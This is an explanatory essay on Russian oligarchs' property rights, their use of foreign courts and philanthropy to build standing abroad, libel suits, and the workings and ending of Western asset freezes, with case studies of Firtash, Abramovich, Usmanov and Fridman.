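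Olson's theory does include a ruler, but it doesn't easily explain the timing of Russia's confiscations. Vladimir Putin has dominated Russia since 2000, so the theory implies that he should have learned to take the long view, yet the largest confiscations began after 2022. The war and his age may have shortened his time horizon, but nobody can measure a ruler's horizon separately from what he does, so this explanation could fit almost any behaviour.

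### How well it fits the United States

America seems a more hopeful case, since it had robber barons and still ended up with strong courts. Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argue that Russia's weak investor protection and corruption were typical of middle-income democracies, and of parts of nineteenth-century America. Hoff and Stiglitz reply that American courts of the time enforced contracts well. They also say that the robber barons became heroes because they founded new industries, whereas Russia's new owners took over existing companies.

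This contrast is a little too simple. During the fight for the Erie Railroad, each side got court orders from friendly judges, and the promoters of Crédit Mobilier grew rich by overcharging their own railroad. Jay Gould both stripped railroads and built them, although the model treats these as alternatives.

The magnates did want some kinds of law, since they relied on courts to enforce their contracts and protect their shares. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad companies supported much of the federal regulation of their industry. They backed the Elkins Act of 1903, for example, because secret rebates were costing them money. This is the best American evidence for the optimistic claim, but the companies were supporting a ban on a practice that was no longer profitable for them.

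Much of the pressure for laws against the magnates' other methods came from farmers, small shippers, journalists and voters. Hoff and Stiglitz leave these groups out because they assume that those who control assets decide the outcome. Olson's stalemate fits better, since power was spread among rival companies, states and parties, and no magnate could dominate them all. But American courts already existed when the magnates grew rich, so the magnates' history shows that people with irregular fortunes can live with the rule of law, and is much weaker evidence on whether they would create it.

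### Using another country's courts

Access to foreign courts gave Russian owners a further reason not to demand better ones at home. Hoff and Stiglitz call this the best of both worlds, because an owner could strip assets where the law was weak and keep the proceeds where it was strong. Sharafutdinova and Dawisha, in *The Escape from Institution-Building in a Globalized World* (2017), call this practice institutional arbitrage and argue that it has held back the rule of law in Russia.

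London was the favourite venue. In 2012 as much as 60 percent of its Commercial Court's work involved parties from Russia or other former Soviet states, according to the Law Gazette, and many of the disputes had no connection with England. One mundane reason, according to Mohamedbhai's *The boom in Russian litigation in London*, is that many oligarchs lived there, which often gave English judges the authority to hear their cases.

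Boris Berezovsky was among them. *Russian Rule of Law Being Imposed by British Courts* (Narizhnaya, 2011) reported that he had been involved in more than 20 disputes in Russia and Britain. He thought nobody could reform Russia's courts and that English ones offered the best chance of justice. In 2007 he sued Roman Abramovich in London for more than $5 billion, claiming that Abramovich had intimidated him into selling his interest in Sibneft too cheaply. Abramovich replied that Berezovsky had never owned a share of Sibneft and that he had paid Berezovsky for political protection. In 2012 the judge believed Abramovich and dismissed the claim. Both men had profited from loans for shares, and a judge neither could control decided their dispute, but the case did not improve any court in Russia.

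Critics object to Britain's part in this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The power of money* (2021) quotes Lisa Nandy, then Labour's foreign affairs spokeswoman, as saying that corrupt elites were using open institutions "to defend ill-gotten gains". But English judges also rule against oligarchs, and closing the courts to cases involving them would leave their victims with nowhere to sue.

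Foreign courts protect money abroad much better than they protect companies at home. The Law Gazette pointed out that Britain and Russia have no treaty requiring Russian courts to enforce English judgments, so a London judge can do little for the owner of a Siberian smelter. This gives owners another reason to turn companies into cash and move it abroad, which in Hoff and Stiglitz's terms raises *θ*.

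Sanctions have since made London less useful to rich Russians. Mishcon de Reya's *Fall in the number of foreign litigants resolving commercial disputes* quotes a partner at the firm who suspects that some are going elsewhere or choosing confidential arbitration. If relying on foreign institutions weakened owners' demand for law at home, those who can no longer do so should press harder for it. Russia's main business lobby did spend years asking for a firm time limit on privatisation claims, and in 2026 it got one with a large exception for corruption cases. But sanctions may not have prompted the lobbying, because the state was also confiscating more companies in those years.

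## How money buys standing abroad

Most of what an oligarch wants abroad depends on people who can turn him away, such as bankers, visa officers, headteachers and business partners. Courts are an exception, because they will hear his case whether or not anyone respects him. If his own government may turn on him, he has good reason to win these people over early, since he may one day need a country to live in and a safe place to keep his money. Prelec (2022), in *The Magic Wand of Reputation Laundering*, adds that a good name abroad helps kleptocrats keep power at home. A good name gives only limited protection, though. Mikhail Khodorkovsky had many admirers in the West and still spent ten years in prison.

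### Lawyers, publicists and wealth managers

In cities such as London, New York and Dubai, an industry helps rich newcomers become respectable. According to Prelec, public relations firms help a client present a "coherent narrative" about himself. Law firms help him move his family, buy property and apply for visas, and they send warning letters to journalists. Wealth managers invest his money. Charities and universities then give him something admirable to be known for.

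These services reinforce one another, because each firm or official tends to treat the previous one's approval as evidence that the money is clean. Britain's investor visa let foreigners live in the country if they invested £1 million, later £2 million. Until 2015, they could get the visa before opening a British bank account. Transparency International's British branch found that banks took the visa as a sign that the government had checked the applicant's money, while the government relied on the banks to check it.

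In a 2023 study, the political scientists Alexander Cooley, John Heathershaw and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira call these networks "transnational uncivil society". The University of Exeter's *Strategies of kleptocrats and their enablers are becoming increasingly sophisticated, experts warn* (2023) summarises the study. Kleptocrats drive activists out of their own countries, then use lobbyists, lawyers, private investigators and Interpol warrants against critics abroad. A kleptocrat and his adviser may start with an ordinary contract, but they come to depend on each other as each gradually learns about the other's questionable or illegal conduct.

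*Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023), by Ho-Chun Herbert Chang, Brooke Harrington and two colleagues, used leaked offshore records to map which advisers served which rich clients. When the researchers simulated removing people from these networks, the networks fell apart most easily after the loss of a few well-connected wealth managers. Russian clients were especially exposed because they relied on a handful of small specialist firms. The researchers concluded that governments might achieve more by sanctioning advisers than by sanctioning oligarchs. But the leaks came from only some offshore providers, so the real networks may be less fragile than they appear on the map.

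Most of this work is lawful, and honest clients buy it too. A businessman fleeing a corrupt government needs a lawyer and a visa at least as much as one who profited from that government.

### Residence and citizenship for sale

Some states sell status directly. A golden visa gives an investor the right to live in a country, and citizenship by investment gives them a passport. Several Caribbean countries sell citizenship for a minimum of about $200,000. Kristin Surak's *The Golden Passport* (2023) describes buyers who have no plans to move and want a second passport as insurance against trouble at home.

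European governments have become less willing to sell residence and citizenship. Britain closed its investor visa in February 2022, and ministers later told Parliament that ten Russians had used it before Britain sanctioned them. In April 2025 the European Union's top court ruled that Malta had broken EU law by selling citizenship, because Maltese citizens are automatically EU citizens.

Citizenship can protect its holder in ways that a visa does not. De Puy Kamp and Chapman's *'It's shameful'* quotes Casey Michel, a writer on kleptocracy, as saying that neither the United States nor Britain can sanction its own citizens. He is broadly right about the United States but wrong about Britain. In 2022 Britain sanctioned Graham Phillips, a British video blogger who supported Russia's war.

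A British citizen can also give money to political parties. Chatham House, a research institute in London, reported that Lubov Chernukhina, the wife of a former Russian deputy finance minister, gave the Conservatives more than £2.1 million after she became British. That was enough for her to attend monthly meetings with the prime minister. Her lawyers said she had declared the donations properly and that neither the Kremlin nor anyone else had influenced them.

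### Four ways to use a university

*Foreign Donations in the Higher Education Sector of the United States* (Cooley, Prelec and Heathershaw, 2022) describes four ways a donor can improve his reputation through a university. The most powerful is to pay for a research centre or a course, which ties the donor to the university's main work. In 2018 a British foundation gave Oxford £10 million for a centre that studies Azerbaijan, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Nargiz Pashayeva, the sister-in-law of Azerbaijan's president, had links to the foundation and joined the centre's board. Oxford did not name the original donor, but it told Prelec that its committee knew who the donor was and that the donor was not a government. The centre's academics say that they control its research. Critics worry more about self-censorship, which is hard to detect because nobody has to give an order.

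A donor can also put his name on a building or a professorship. The name may stay there for generations, which is a problem for the university if his reputation worsens. In 2004 Harvard's divinity school agreed to return $2.5 million to the president of the United Arab Emirates. Students, staff and alumni had protested about his alleged links to an organisation that promoted Holocaust denial.

The third way is an honorary degree or a seat on a governing board. Viktor Vekselberg, a Russian metals and oil billionaire, joined the board of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2010. He was also president of the Skolkovo Foundation, which was working with MIT on a $300 million project to create a technology university near Moscow. MIT reappointed him in 2015, a year after the FBI's Boston office had warned that the foundation might be a way for Russia to gain access to sensitive American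 research. The new university's provost said this did not happen there. MIT removed Vekselberg from its board only after the United States sanctioned him in 2018, and it kept working with Skolkovo until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The fourth way is to get a relative admitted to a university. A Chinese pharmaceuticals billionaire's family reportedly paid $6.5 million to William Singer, an American admissions consultant who later pleaded guilty to running a bribery scheme. Their daughter entered Stanford as a sailing recruit, although she had never sailed competitively. The family said Singer had misled them and that they had meant the money as an ordinary donation. Cooley and colleagues concede that such a deal looks more like plain corruption than reputation laundering, though a degree from a famous university raises a family's standing.

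*Paying for a World Class Affiliation* (Cooley, Prelec and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also discusses invitations to speak, which may cost the speaker nothing. Isabel dos Santos, the daughter of Angola's former president, spoke to a student association at Yale in 2018. Two years later, leaked documents drew attention to how she had built her fortune. She denies wrongdoing.

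### What British fundraisers said about their checks

For the same research, Cooley and colleagues surveyed the officials who handle gifts at the 24 leading British research universities in the Russell Group. Seventeen universities answered between July and September 2020, and the researchers then held 13 long interviews. They also approached 20 leading American universities, but only three agreed to an interview.

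All 17 British universities had ethical guidelines for gifts. Eight had no independent committee to judge large gifts and left the decision to senior managers, who also had to balance budgets. Some lesser-known British universities gave their closest scrutiny to any gift above £10,000, while at some Ivy League universities the threshold was $10 million or more. A check could take 20 minutes for a gift from an elderly former student and 18 months for a large gift from a stranger.

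In the survey, no university reported formally rejecting more than four gifts in the previous year, and some reported rejecting none. The officers said they dropped unsuitable donors long before a committee saw them. That may well be true, but it leaves few records to check. The survey probably makes the sector look better than it is, because the officers were describing their own work and the universities with the weakest procedures had the least reason to reply.

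These checks mostly establish whether a university can lawfully take the money. A donor passes if he is not under sanctions or facing criminal charges. But such a donor may be the kind who gains most from reputation laundering, since a university would turn away anyone under sanctions, and someone with a good reputation doesn't need to launder it. If his friends at home control the prosecutors, the absence of charges is weak evidence that he did nothing wrong.

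The officers admitted that they looked harder at donors from countries in the news, so donors from corrupt countries that get little coverage face less scrutiny. One interviewee saw an advantage in how little universities can find out about some foreign donors, because if a scandal broke, "we can say that we honestly did not know".

### Counting the gifts to American non-profits

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *America's Cultural Institutions Are Quietly Fueled by Russian Corruption*, first published in *Foreign Policy* in October 2020, contains the best-known estimate of such giving. The Collective estimated that seven oligarchs gave between $372 million and $435 million to more than 200 American universities, museums, think tanks and other non-profits over about two decades. It describes the seven as post-Soviet, though news reports often call them Russian. It chose them for their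 connections to efforts to interfere in American politics.

The researchers combined a commercial database of donations with non-profits' tax filings and annual reports. Many of these documents give only a range for each gift, such as "$1 million to $5 million", so the researchers' total is also a range. It omits gifts that left no public trace. The researchers did not allege that any of the donations were illegal.

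A few people probably account for most of the money. De Puy Kamp and Chapman list gifts by Len Blavatnik, a Ukrainian-born investor, of $200 million to Harvard's medical school, $35 million to Yale, $25 million to Carnegie Hall and $12 million to the Council on Foreign Relations. These total $272 million. If the Collective counted them, well over half of its total came from one man, so the total is poor evidence of what oligarchs in general do. NonProfit PRO's *Have You Received Charitable Donations From Russian Oligarchs?* gives a similar total, around $400 million from nine donors over 15 years, and notes that two of them were especially active.

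Blavatnik is also a contested example. He made much of his money in Russian oil and aluminium as a partner of Vekselberg, and Michel argues that nobody could have done so without political, criminal or oligarchic connections. A spokesperson replied that Blavatnik has been an American citizen for almost 40 years and is not involved in Russian politics or government.

### Dmytro Firtash and Cambridge

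Dmytro Firtash made his fortune importing Russian and Central Asian gas to Ukraine with the Russian company Gazprom, according to AFP's *Austrian court rejects Ukraine tycoon's US extradition* (2025). In 2008 he began to support Ukrainian studies at Cambridge. In 2010 university officials travelled to Kyiv to sign an agreement that made the programme permanent and paid for two teaching posts. The University of Cambridge's *Statement on funding related to Russia and Ukraine* puts this gift at £4.6 million and says that his foundation has no influence over how the university uses it. The gift also brought him publicity in Ukraine, where more than 50 media outlets carried the news, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Becomes a Permanent Home for Ukrainian Studies*.

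In July 2010, two months before the signing, the *Kyiv Post* published an article about Firtash's gas business that he said implied corruption. He sued the newspaper for libel in London and cited his Cambridge gifts as evidence of his ties to Britain. Perhaps 21 people in Britain had downloaded the article, according to Press Gazette's *Libel tourism bid in UK against Ukrainian newspaper fails* (2011). In February 2011 John Leslie, who heard the case, dismissed it and called the connection to England "tenuous in the extreme". Index on Censorship reported that Firtash had no home or active business in England and had wrongly given a colleague's address in Knightsbridge.

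Cambridge nevertheless gave Firtash a medal for outstanding philanthropy in 2012, when a search for criminal charges against him would have found none. In 2013 he pledged another £1.95 million, and that June an American grand jury secretly indicted him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Defendants Indicted In Alleged Conspiracy To Bribe Government Officials In India* describes an alleged plan, starting in 2006, to pay at least $18.5 million in bribes for licences to mine titanium. The charges became public only after Austrian police arrested him in Vienna in 2014. He denies them and calls them political. Cambridge had received £250,000 of the 2013 pledge but never spent it.

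Firtash paid €125 million in bail and fought extradition from Austria for eleven years. A court refused to extradite him in 2015 because it thought the charges were politically motivated. Higher courts disagreed in 2017 and 2019, but he got the case reopened with new evidence. He eventually avoided extradition because Belarus's embassy had named him in 2021 as an adviser to its mission to UNIDO, a United Nations agency in Vienna. Austria's foreign ministry and UNIDO both refused to accredit him, according to Reform.news' *Austrian Court Refuses to Extradite Ukrainian Oligarch Due to Belarusian Diplomatic Immunity*, but the court held that the embassy's letters were enough to give him immunity. Prosecutors missed the deadline for an appeal, and AP's *Austrian court rules against extradition of Ukrainian businessman to US* (December 2025) reported that the decision was final. No court has ruled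 on whether he paid the bribes.

Britain had sanctioned him the year before. The UK government's *UK cracks down on dirty money with fresh sanctions* accused him of extracting hundreds of millions of pounds from Ukraine through corruption and hiding tens of millions in British property. The government also sanctioned his wife and a financial "fixer" based in Britain. The official reasons, reproduced in the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2024), include the alleged bribes for mining licences, which nobody has proved at a trial.

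The post from Belarus was far more useful to him than his gifts to Cambridge. The gifts brought him praise, a medal and good publicity in two countries, but they did not get him a hearing in an English court or stop the British government from freezing his assets.

### Libel suits and threats

Suing critics is another way to defend a reputation. English law has long attracted rich claimants, because a defendant who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it, and a defence is very expensive. Suppose a book will earn its publisher £100,000, and defending it in court would cost £1 million. Even if the publisher wins and recovers £700,000 of that from the claimant, it still has to pay £300,000, three times what the book will earn. So it may drop the book even if it is sure that every word is true.

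Critics call such a case a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, meaning that the plaintiff sues to exhaust the defendant and not because the case has merit. Often a threat to sue, or just the fear of one, is enough. In 2014 Cambridge University Press dropped *Putin's Kleptocracy*, by the American political scientist Karen Dawisha. It said that even if it won a lawsuit, the disruption and expense "would be more than we could afford". An American publisher released the book instead. Chatham House quotes a British journalist who said that more than half of the critical material on one former Russian official was cut, largely because of legal threats.

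In 2021 several Russian billionaires and the state oil company Rosneft sued HarperCollins over *Putin's People*, by the journalist Catherine Belton. Free-speech groups called Roman Abramovich's claim a SLAPP, but it had some basis, since the publisher settled by apologising and changing the text. A rich man can be the victim of a false story, and a law that barred him from suing would be unfair. It is hard to write a rule that stops abusive claims early without also stopping good ones.

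American and English lawmakers have tried to limit cross-border libel suits. Since 2010 American courts can enforce a foreign libel judgment only if the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does or the defendant would have lost in America too. England's Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants to show serious harm to their reputation, and bars most claims against defendants based abroad unless England is clearly the best place to hear them. In October 2013 a judge dismissed a claim by Pavel Karpov, a retired Russian policeman, against the financier William Browder. AP reported that the judge saw "a degree of artificiality" in Karpov's wish to protect his reputation in England, where he was barely known.

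Claimants adapted to the 2013 law by suing under privacy and data-protection rules instead. Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, two of the billionaires who sued over Belton's book, brought a data-protection claim and settled it. In 2023 Parliament called for court rules, limited to cases about economic crime, that would let judges strike out a SLAPP before trial unless the claimant showed that he would probably win. A 2024 EU directive gave member states until May 2026 to let courts in cross-border cases dismiss clearly unfounded claims early.

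These laws do little about a letter that frightens an editor before any case begins. The body that regulates English solicitors warned them in 2022 not to make misleading or baseless threats. It can discipline a solicitor who does, but only if someone reports the letter.

### The case for taking the money

Many donors whom critics accuse of reputation laundering have never faced a criminal charge, and some probably just want to pay for medical research or the study of their own culture. One question in the 2021 version of the university study is whether universities should draw the line at rumours, serious allegations, an indictment or a conviction. A university that waits for a conviction will accept almost anyone from a country whose ruler protects his friends, while one that acts on rumours makes it possible for a businessman's rivals to ruin him by planting a story.

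Universities also lose income when they refuse gifts. British and Irish universities nearly tripled their income from donations in about a decade, to £1.3 billion a year, and small humanities departments often have no other way to grow. Oxford kept Blavatnik's name on its school of government after the invasion of Ukraine, saying the school would not exist without him and he had never tried to direct its work.

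Firtash's money likewise pays for people to teach Ukrainian language and literature, which is valuable whatever he did. As with Rockefeller's gift to the missionaries in 1905, returning the £4.6 million would mainly benefit the donor, and keeping it doesn't oblige anyone to honour him. Because of the sanctions, Cambridge would now need a government licence to return it.

### How to tell laundering from ordinary giving

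A gift looks much the same whatever the donor's motive, so the best evidence of motive would be documents, such as a contract in which a public relations firm promises to offset a client's bad press by finding a university for the client to support. Leaks and lawsuits occasionally reveal such documents.

Without documents, researchers could look at timing. Suppose that after a corruption scandal the donors involved increase their publicised gifts from $1 million a year to $3 million, while similar donors without a scandal go from $1 million to $1.5 million. The scandal would explain about $1.5 million a year of the giving. The evidence that the donors were buying standing would be stronger if the extra gifts went mainly to famous institutions in countries where they wanted visas or bank accounts, and if their anonymous giving did not increase. The Collective's total can't show any of this,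 because it covers only seven men, whom the researchers chose for their political connections, and has no comparison group.

How a donor later uses a gift is also evidence of why they gave it. When Firtash sued a newspaper over an article, he cited his donations to defend his reputation. But he had started giving two years before the article appeared, and he may have cared about Ukrainian studies all along.

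## Asset freezes and sanctions: what they stop and how they end

Russia's richest businessmen had standing abroad, but it did little to protect them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within weeks, Western governments had frozen many of their bank accounts, houses and yachts. No court had convicted them of a crime, and they still owned the property. A freeze can make a fortune almost unusable for years, but governments usually decide when it ends, for reasons that may have nothing to do with where the money came from.

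### What a freeze does

The European Union freezes people's assets by adding them to a list, and the freeze takes effect at once in all 27 member states. Under the main regulation on Ukraine, the freeze covers everything that a listed person owns, holds or controls, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026).

Suppose a listed man has €1 million in a Paris bank, a flat he rents out and 30 percent of a factory. The bank must block the account and tell the authorities. He can't sell the flat or borrow against it, and his tenant can pay rent only into a frozen account. He also can't vote at the factory's shareholder meetings, under a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) in a Dutch case. The interest and rent still build up in his name.

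Governments can license exceptions, usually for living expenses, legal fees and particular sales. Anyone who pays a listed person without a licence risks punishment. In Britain, the authorities can fine a firm even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules, so banks have good reason to block a payment when in doubt.

A freeze has no effect in countries that haven't joined the sanctions. Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, two of the first businessmen the EU sanctioned in 2022, still had an estimated $14 billion and $16.6 billion in September 2026, according to Forbes figures quoted in The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years, lifts restrictions on billionaires* (2026). These figures include assets the men own but may not be able to use.

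### Why governments listed these owners

The 2022 listings were based mostly on a person's current ties to the Russian state or economy, not on how he had made his money. Since 2023 the EU has been able to list any leading businessperson operating in Russia, and anyone doing business in a sector that provides the Russian government with substantial revenue. To list someone, a British minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person supports the Russian government or benefits from it, for example by running a company in an important industry.

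Someone who had honestly built a Siberian steelworks could therefore qualify for a freeze, while someone who had stolen one, sold it and left Russia for good might not. The EU also does not have to show that a businessman supports the war. In March 2026 its top court upheld freezes on five businessmen because people so important to Russia's economy "may indirectly facilitate the financing" of the country's actions, according to *EU Court of Justice confirms freezing of funds of five leading businesspersons* (Torbidoni, 2026).

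When Britain sanctioned Roman Abramovich, it cited tax breaks his companies had received and past share deals with the state on favourable terms as evidence of his ties to the Kremlin, but it did not treat them as crimes.

Listing people for their current ties is fast because nobody has to prove what happened at an auction in 1995. But a listed person can then try to get off the list by cutting those ties. Britain delisted the banker Oleg Tinkov in 2023 after he had condemned the war and given up his Russian citizenship. The EU delisted Arkady Volozh, a founder of the technology company Yandex, in 2024 after he too had condemned the war, and neither man had to account for the origins of his fortune.

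For an owner whose assets are frozen, selling a Russian business is harder than condemning a war. He may need a licence to sell, many buyers don't want to deal with him, and officials may suspect that the sale is fake.

### Proving who controls an asset

Rich people often hold property through companies, relatives and trusts, so a bank has to work out whether property in another name really belongs to someone on a sanctions list. Banks usually start with the size of the listed person's stake. Two Lithuanian banks froze the assets of the company EM System because a listed Belarusian owned half of it, according to Agence Europe's *Assets of a company not sanctioned by EU can be frozen*. The EU's top court held in 2026 that a 50 percent stake creates a presumption of control. The company and the listed person must have a chance to rebut it, as Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board explains in *Assets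 of non-listed companies may be frozen if controlled by sanctioned persons*.

If two sanctioned partners each own 30 percent of a company, American rules add the stakes together and block the company. British rules generally don't, unless the two have agreed to act together or one of them controls the company in some other way.

Control without shares is much harder to prove. In 2022 Lithuania froze the funds of Inter Rao Lietuva, an electricity importer indirectly owned by a Russian company with state-owned shareholders. Officials argued that Vladimir Putin controlled it because he had unlimited power over Russian business. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The existence of control over a company by a person subject to* (2026) explains why that argument was insufficient. Judges may consider informal influence, but the authorities need solid evidence that Putin controls this particular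 company. Without the ruling, officials could have used the same argument to freeze the funds of almost any Russian firm.

In a trust, a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who manages them for the benefit of others. Several Russians whom the EU put on its sanctions list had already used trusts to separate themselves from their property. In one case, a businessman's wife replaced him as the beneficiary of a Bermuda trust, and the EU listed them both. The trust's terms barred listed people from receiving anything.

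The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Restrictive measures* (2026) reports that, despite such terms, assets can count as a listed person's if in practice he can use them, benefit from them or influence the trustee. Warning signs include needlessly complex structures and companies set up shortly before the sanctions. An English judge had warned in the Baker case against treating complicated offshore ownership as suspicious in itself. The two positions are compatible, since the European judges treated complexity as one indication among several, but officials will be tempted to rely heavily on it.

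A month later, a German court showed the limits of this broad definition. The superyacht Dilbar, which media reports had linked to Usmanov, belonged to The Sister Trust. German police had identified his sister as the owner in 2022, and the EU listed her too, but it removed her in March 2025. After that, the authorities had to connect the yacht with Usmanov himself. In June 2026, the administrative court in Frankfurt ruled that they had not shown he had any connection to the trust or influence over it, according to The Moscow Times' *German Court Rules EU Sanctions No Longer Apply to Superyacht* (2026). The authorities could still appeal, but the EU delisted Usmanov in September, which removed most of the practical reason to do so.

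### Why winning in court may not end a freeze

Governments do not have to warn owners before freezing their assets, since they could move the money first. In the Lithuanian case, the EU's top court held that officials must give their reasons as soon as possible afterwards, so that the owner can sue. Global Sanctions notes that if an asset is already frozen, officials must give the owner a hearing before adding the company to a national list, since the owner can no longer suddenly withdraw the money.

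Judges check whether the facts support the government's reasons, but they leave the government a lot of discretion. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court voted four to one to uphold a freeze on the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British-American businessman and longtime associate of Abramovich. Lord Leggatt dissented because he thought the government had not justified so severe a restriction on a citizen's freedom to use his own property. His objection grows stronger the longer a freeze lasts, because freezing someone's assets without a trial is easier to defend as a six-month emergency measure than as an arrangement lasting four years.

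An owner who wins in court may still stay on the sanctions list. The EU's General Court, which hears these cases first, rules only on the decisions he challenged, and governments have usually renewed the list by then. Agence Europe's *Appeals by three members of Pumpyanskiy family upheld by General Court* reports that in April 2025 the court annulled renewals against Dmitry Pumpyansky, a former chairman of the pipe maker TMK, and his wife and son. His lawyers at Lansky complained that he remained listed although the court had ruled for him twice. Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026) reports that the former Russian senator Oleg Tkach won in September 2026 and also stayed on the list. The EU likewise relisted the Moldovan politician Vladimir Plahotniuc through a newer decision.

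If officials find better evidence after a court rejects a listing, they should be able to use it to list the person again. But when they renew the listing on much the same grounds that the court rejected, the right to sue gives the listed person little protection.

### Abramovich and Chelsea

Roman Abramovich bought Chelsea Football Club in 2003, and under his ownership it won every major trophy. Much of the money he spent on it came from the oil company Sibneft, which his side had acquired through the loans-for-shares auctions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Abramovich may owe UK £1bn in unpaid tax* (2025) traced Sibneft money through investment companies in the British Virgin Islands to Camberley, a company that lent it to Chelsea's parent, Fordstam. Abramovich's lawyers said he had always followed professional tax advice.

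On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, Roman Abramovich announced that he would sell Chelsea football club. He said he would not ask the club to repay his loans and that all net proceeds would go to victims of the war. Britain sanctioned him eight days later, after which he could sell only with a government licence. An American-led group bought Chelsea that May. Ministers approved the sale after receiving assurances that neither he nor any other sanctioned person would benefit, according to Morning Star's *Chelsea sale funds to be frozen*.

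Civil Society's *Frustration as Abramovich misses ‘last chance’ to donate £2.5bn Chelsea FC funds* (2026) breaks down the club's £2.54 billion sale price. The buyers kept back £150 million in case the club had to pay fines, and £41.6 million went on fees, which left the seller, Fordstam, with £2.35 billion. That money, with its interest, was still in a frozen British account in November 2026. The two sides disagree about how much should go to charity, who should benefit and why the money should be donated.

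| | British government | Abramovich's side |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The full proceeds, over £2.5 billion | £987 million after repaying loans, by Fordstam's accounts |
| Who may benefit | People in Ukraine, with later investment gains open to victims of other conflicts | Victims of conflict anywhere |
| Reason for paying | A commitment he made in 2022 | A voluntary gift of his own money |

The gap in the amounts comes mainly from the £1.43 billion that Fordstam says it owes Camberley, another company linked to Abramovich. If Fordstam repaid the loan, Camberley would receive more than half of the sale price, although Abramovich said in 2022 that he would not ask for repayment. His position may have changed since. In March 2026 his lawyers told the government that £2.35 billion was "wholly" his and that he intended to distribute it for charitable purposes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian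 Billionaire Abramovich Takes Britain to ECHR Over Jersey Probe* (2026).

In December 2025 the UK government licensed a transfer to a new charitable foundation. The UK Government's *Government gives Abramovich final chance to pay £2.5 billion to Ukraine* describes the terms. Abramovich let a deadline pass the following March. Ministers were still threatening to sue in November, and his lawyers have said he would contest any confiscation. Alison Griffin of Save the Children blamed "reticence from all parties" for the delay.

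The government argues that Abramovich made a binding commitment, so a court would have to decide what he agreed to in 2022 and whether the government can enforce it. This argument does not depend on how he got rich. If the government lost, the money would stay his, and he could use it once the sanctions ended unless another order still covered it.

Jersey, a self-governing island under the British Crown, is investigating the origins of Roman Abramovich's fortune. In 2022 its authorities froze £5.3 billion that they linked to him. They suspect that his companies made corrupt payments in the 1990s to build up the oil company Sibneft and later broke Jersey's sanctions, according to ICIJ's *Chelsea FC faces over six dozen charges for improper conduct* (2025). His lawyers say any suggestion of criminal activity is false, and no country has charged him.

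The Jersey attorney general also obtained a court order placing the assets with a court officer until the investigation and any prosecution are over. Abramovich tried to end the investigation and the order, but Jersey's courts refused. They also rejected his request not to publish the judgment, and in November 2025 Britain's Privy Council declined to hear his appeal on that point (*Roman Arkadyevich Abramovich (Appellant) v His Majesty’s Attorney General (Respondent) No 2*). He has since complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Jersey is stopping money from reaching charity.

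The investigation could also affect the Chelsea money. *Frozen proceeds of Roman Abramovich's Chelsea FC sale 'investigated in Jersey'* (Harris, 2026) quotes a warning in Fordstam's accounts that the funds from Camberley may be proceeds of crime. If prosecutors proved that, the money that ministers want for Ukraine could be forfeited, and Abramovich would never have had a secure claim to it.

He has also lost three times in the EU's General Court, in December 2023, September 2025 and September 2026. In the latest case he argued that the EU had picked him because he was famous. *War in Ukraine* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that the judges pointed instead to his majority stake in the steel and mining group Evraz and his shares in Norilsk Nickel. He is an EU citizen through his Portuguese citizenship, but this did not protect him from the travel ban. The judges also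 said he had not shown that he was unable to sell his Evraz shares.

The renewals he was challenging had expired on 15 March 2026, six months before the judgment. Winning might have helped him claim damages, but it would not have freed his assets, because a later renewal was already in force.

### How Usmanov and Fridman left the list

On 22 September 2026 the EU removed Usmanov and Fridman from its sanctions list. Usmanov made his money mainly in metals, mining and telecommunications. Fridman co-founded Alfa Group, which owns Russia's largest private bank. In 2022 the EU had described Usmanov as one of Putin's favourite oligarchs, but he denies any association with Putin.

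EU sanctions require the agreement of every member government, and the list used to expire every six months unless they all renewed it. Any government could therefore demand a favour by threatening to block the renewal, which would have ended the sanctions on more than 3,000 people and organisations. The Insider cites reports that France and Slovakia wanted Usmanov removed, that Luxembourg supported Fridman, and that Latvia was among the countries opposed. The governments removed both men from the list, along with a former university rector from Crimea and a company linked to a tanker, and extended everyone else's sanctions for three years. A spokesperson for Ireland, which chaired the talks, called this a "difficult compromise".

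Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) says that France secured Usmanov's removal from the EU's Russia sanctions as part of a prisoner release involving Azerbaijan. Meduza's *A triumph of money, filth and hypocrisy* (2026) describes the release as a pardon for a French citizen whom an Azerbaijani court had convicted.

Fridman claimed about $16 billion from Luxembourg over the freezing of his investments. Nobody has shown that the claim changed Luxembourg's position, but it gave the government a reason to want a settlement. Even a 5 percent chance of losing the full amount would mean an expected cost of about $800 million, a large sum for a country with fewer than 700,000 people. In July 2026 Fridman filed a claim against the Netherlands, the third country from which he has sought compensation.

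German prosecutors had meanwhile closed two criminal investigations of Usmanov in return for payments, which German law allows in some cases without a conviction. Frankfurt prosecutors closed a money-laundering case in November 2024 after he paid €4 million. Munich prosecutors dropped a case about suspected sanctions violations in 2025 after he paid €10 million to the state and to charities. In January 2026 a Hamburg court ruled for him in a libel case against the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and barred the newspaper from repeating claims by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to Meduza, the EU had relied on the same claims when it sanctioned Usmanov.

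These results removed some obstacles to delisting him, but court decisions alone don't explain who got off the list. Fridman won in the General Court in April 2024, which found that the EU had too little evidence for his earlier listings, but he stayed on the list for more than two years afterward. Usmanov had lost in the same court that February, yet both men came off the list on the same day, when governments had something to gain from delisting them.

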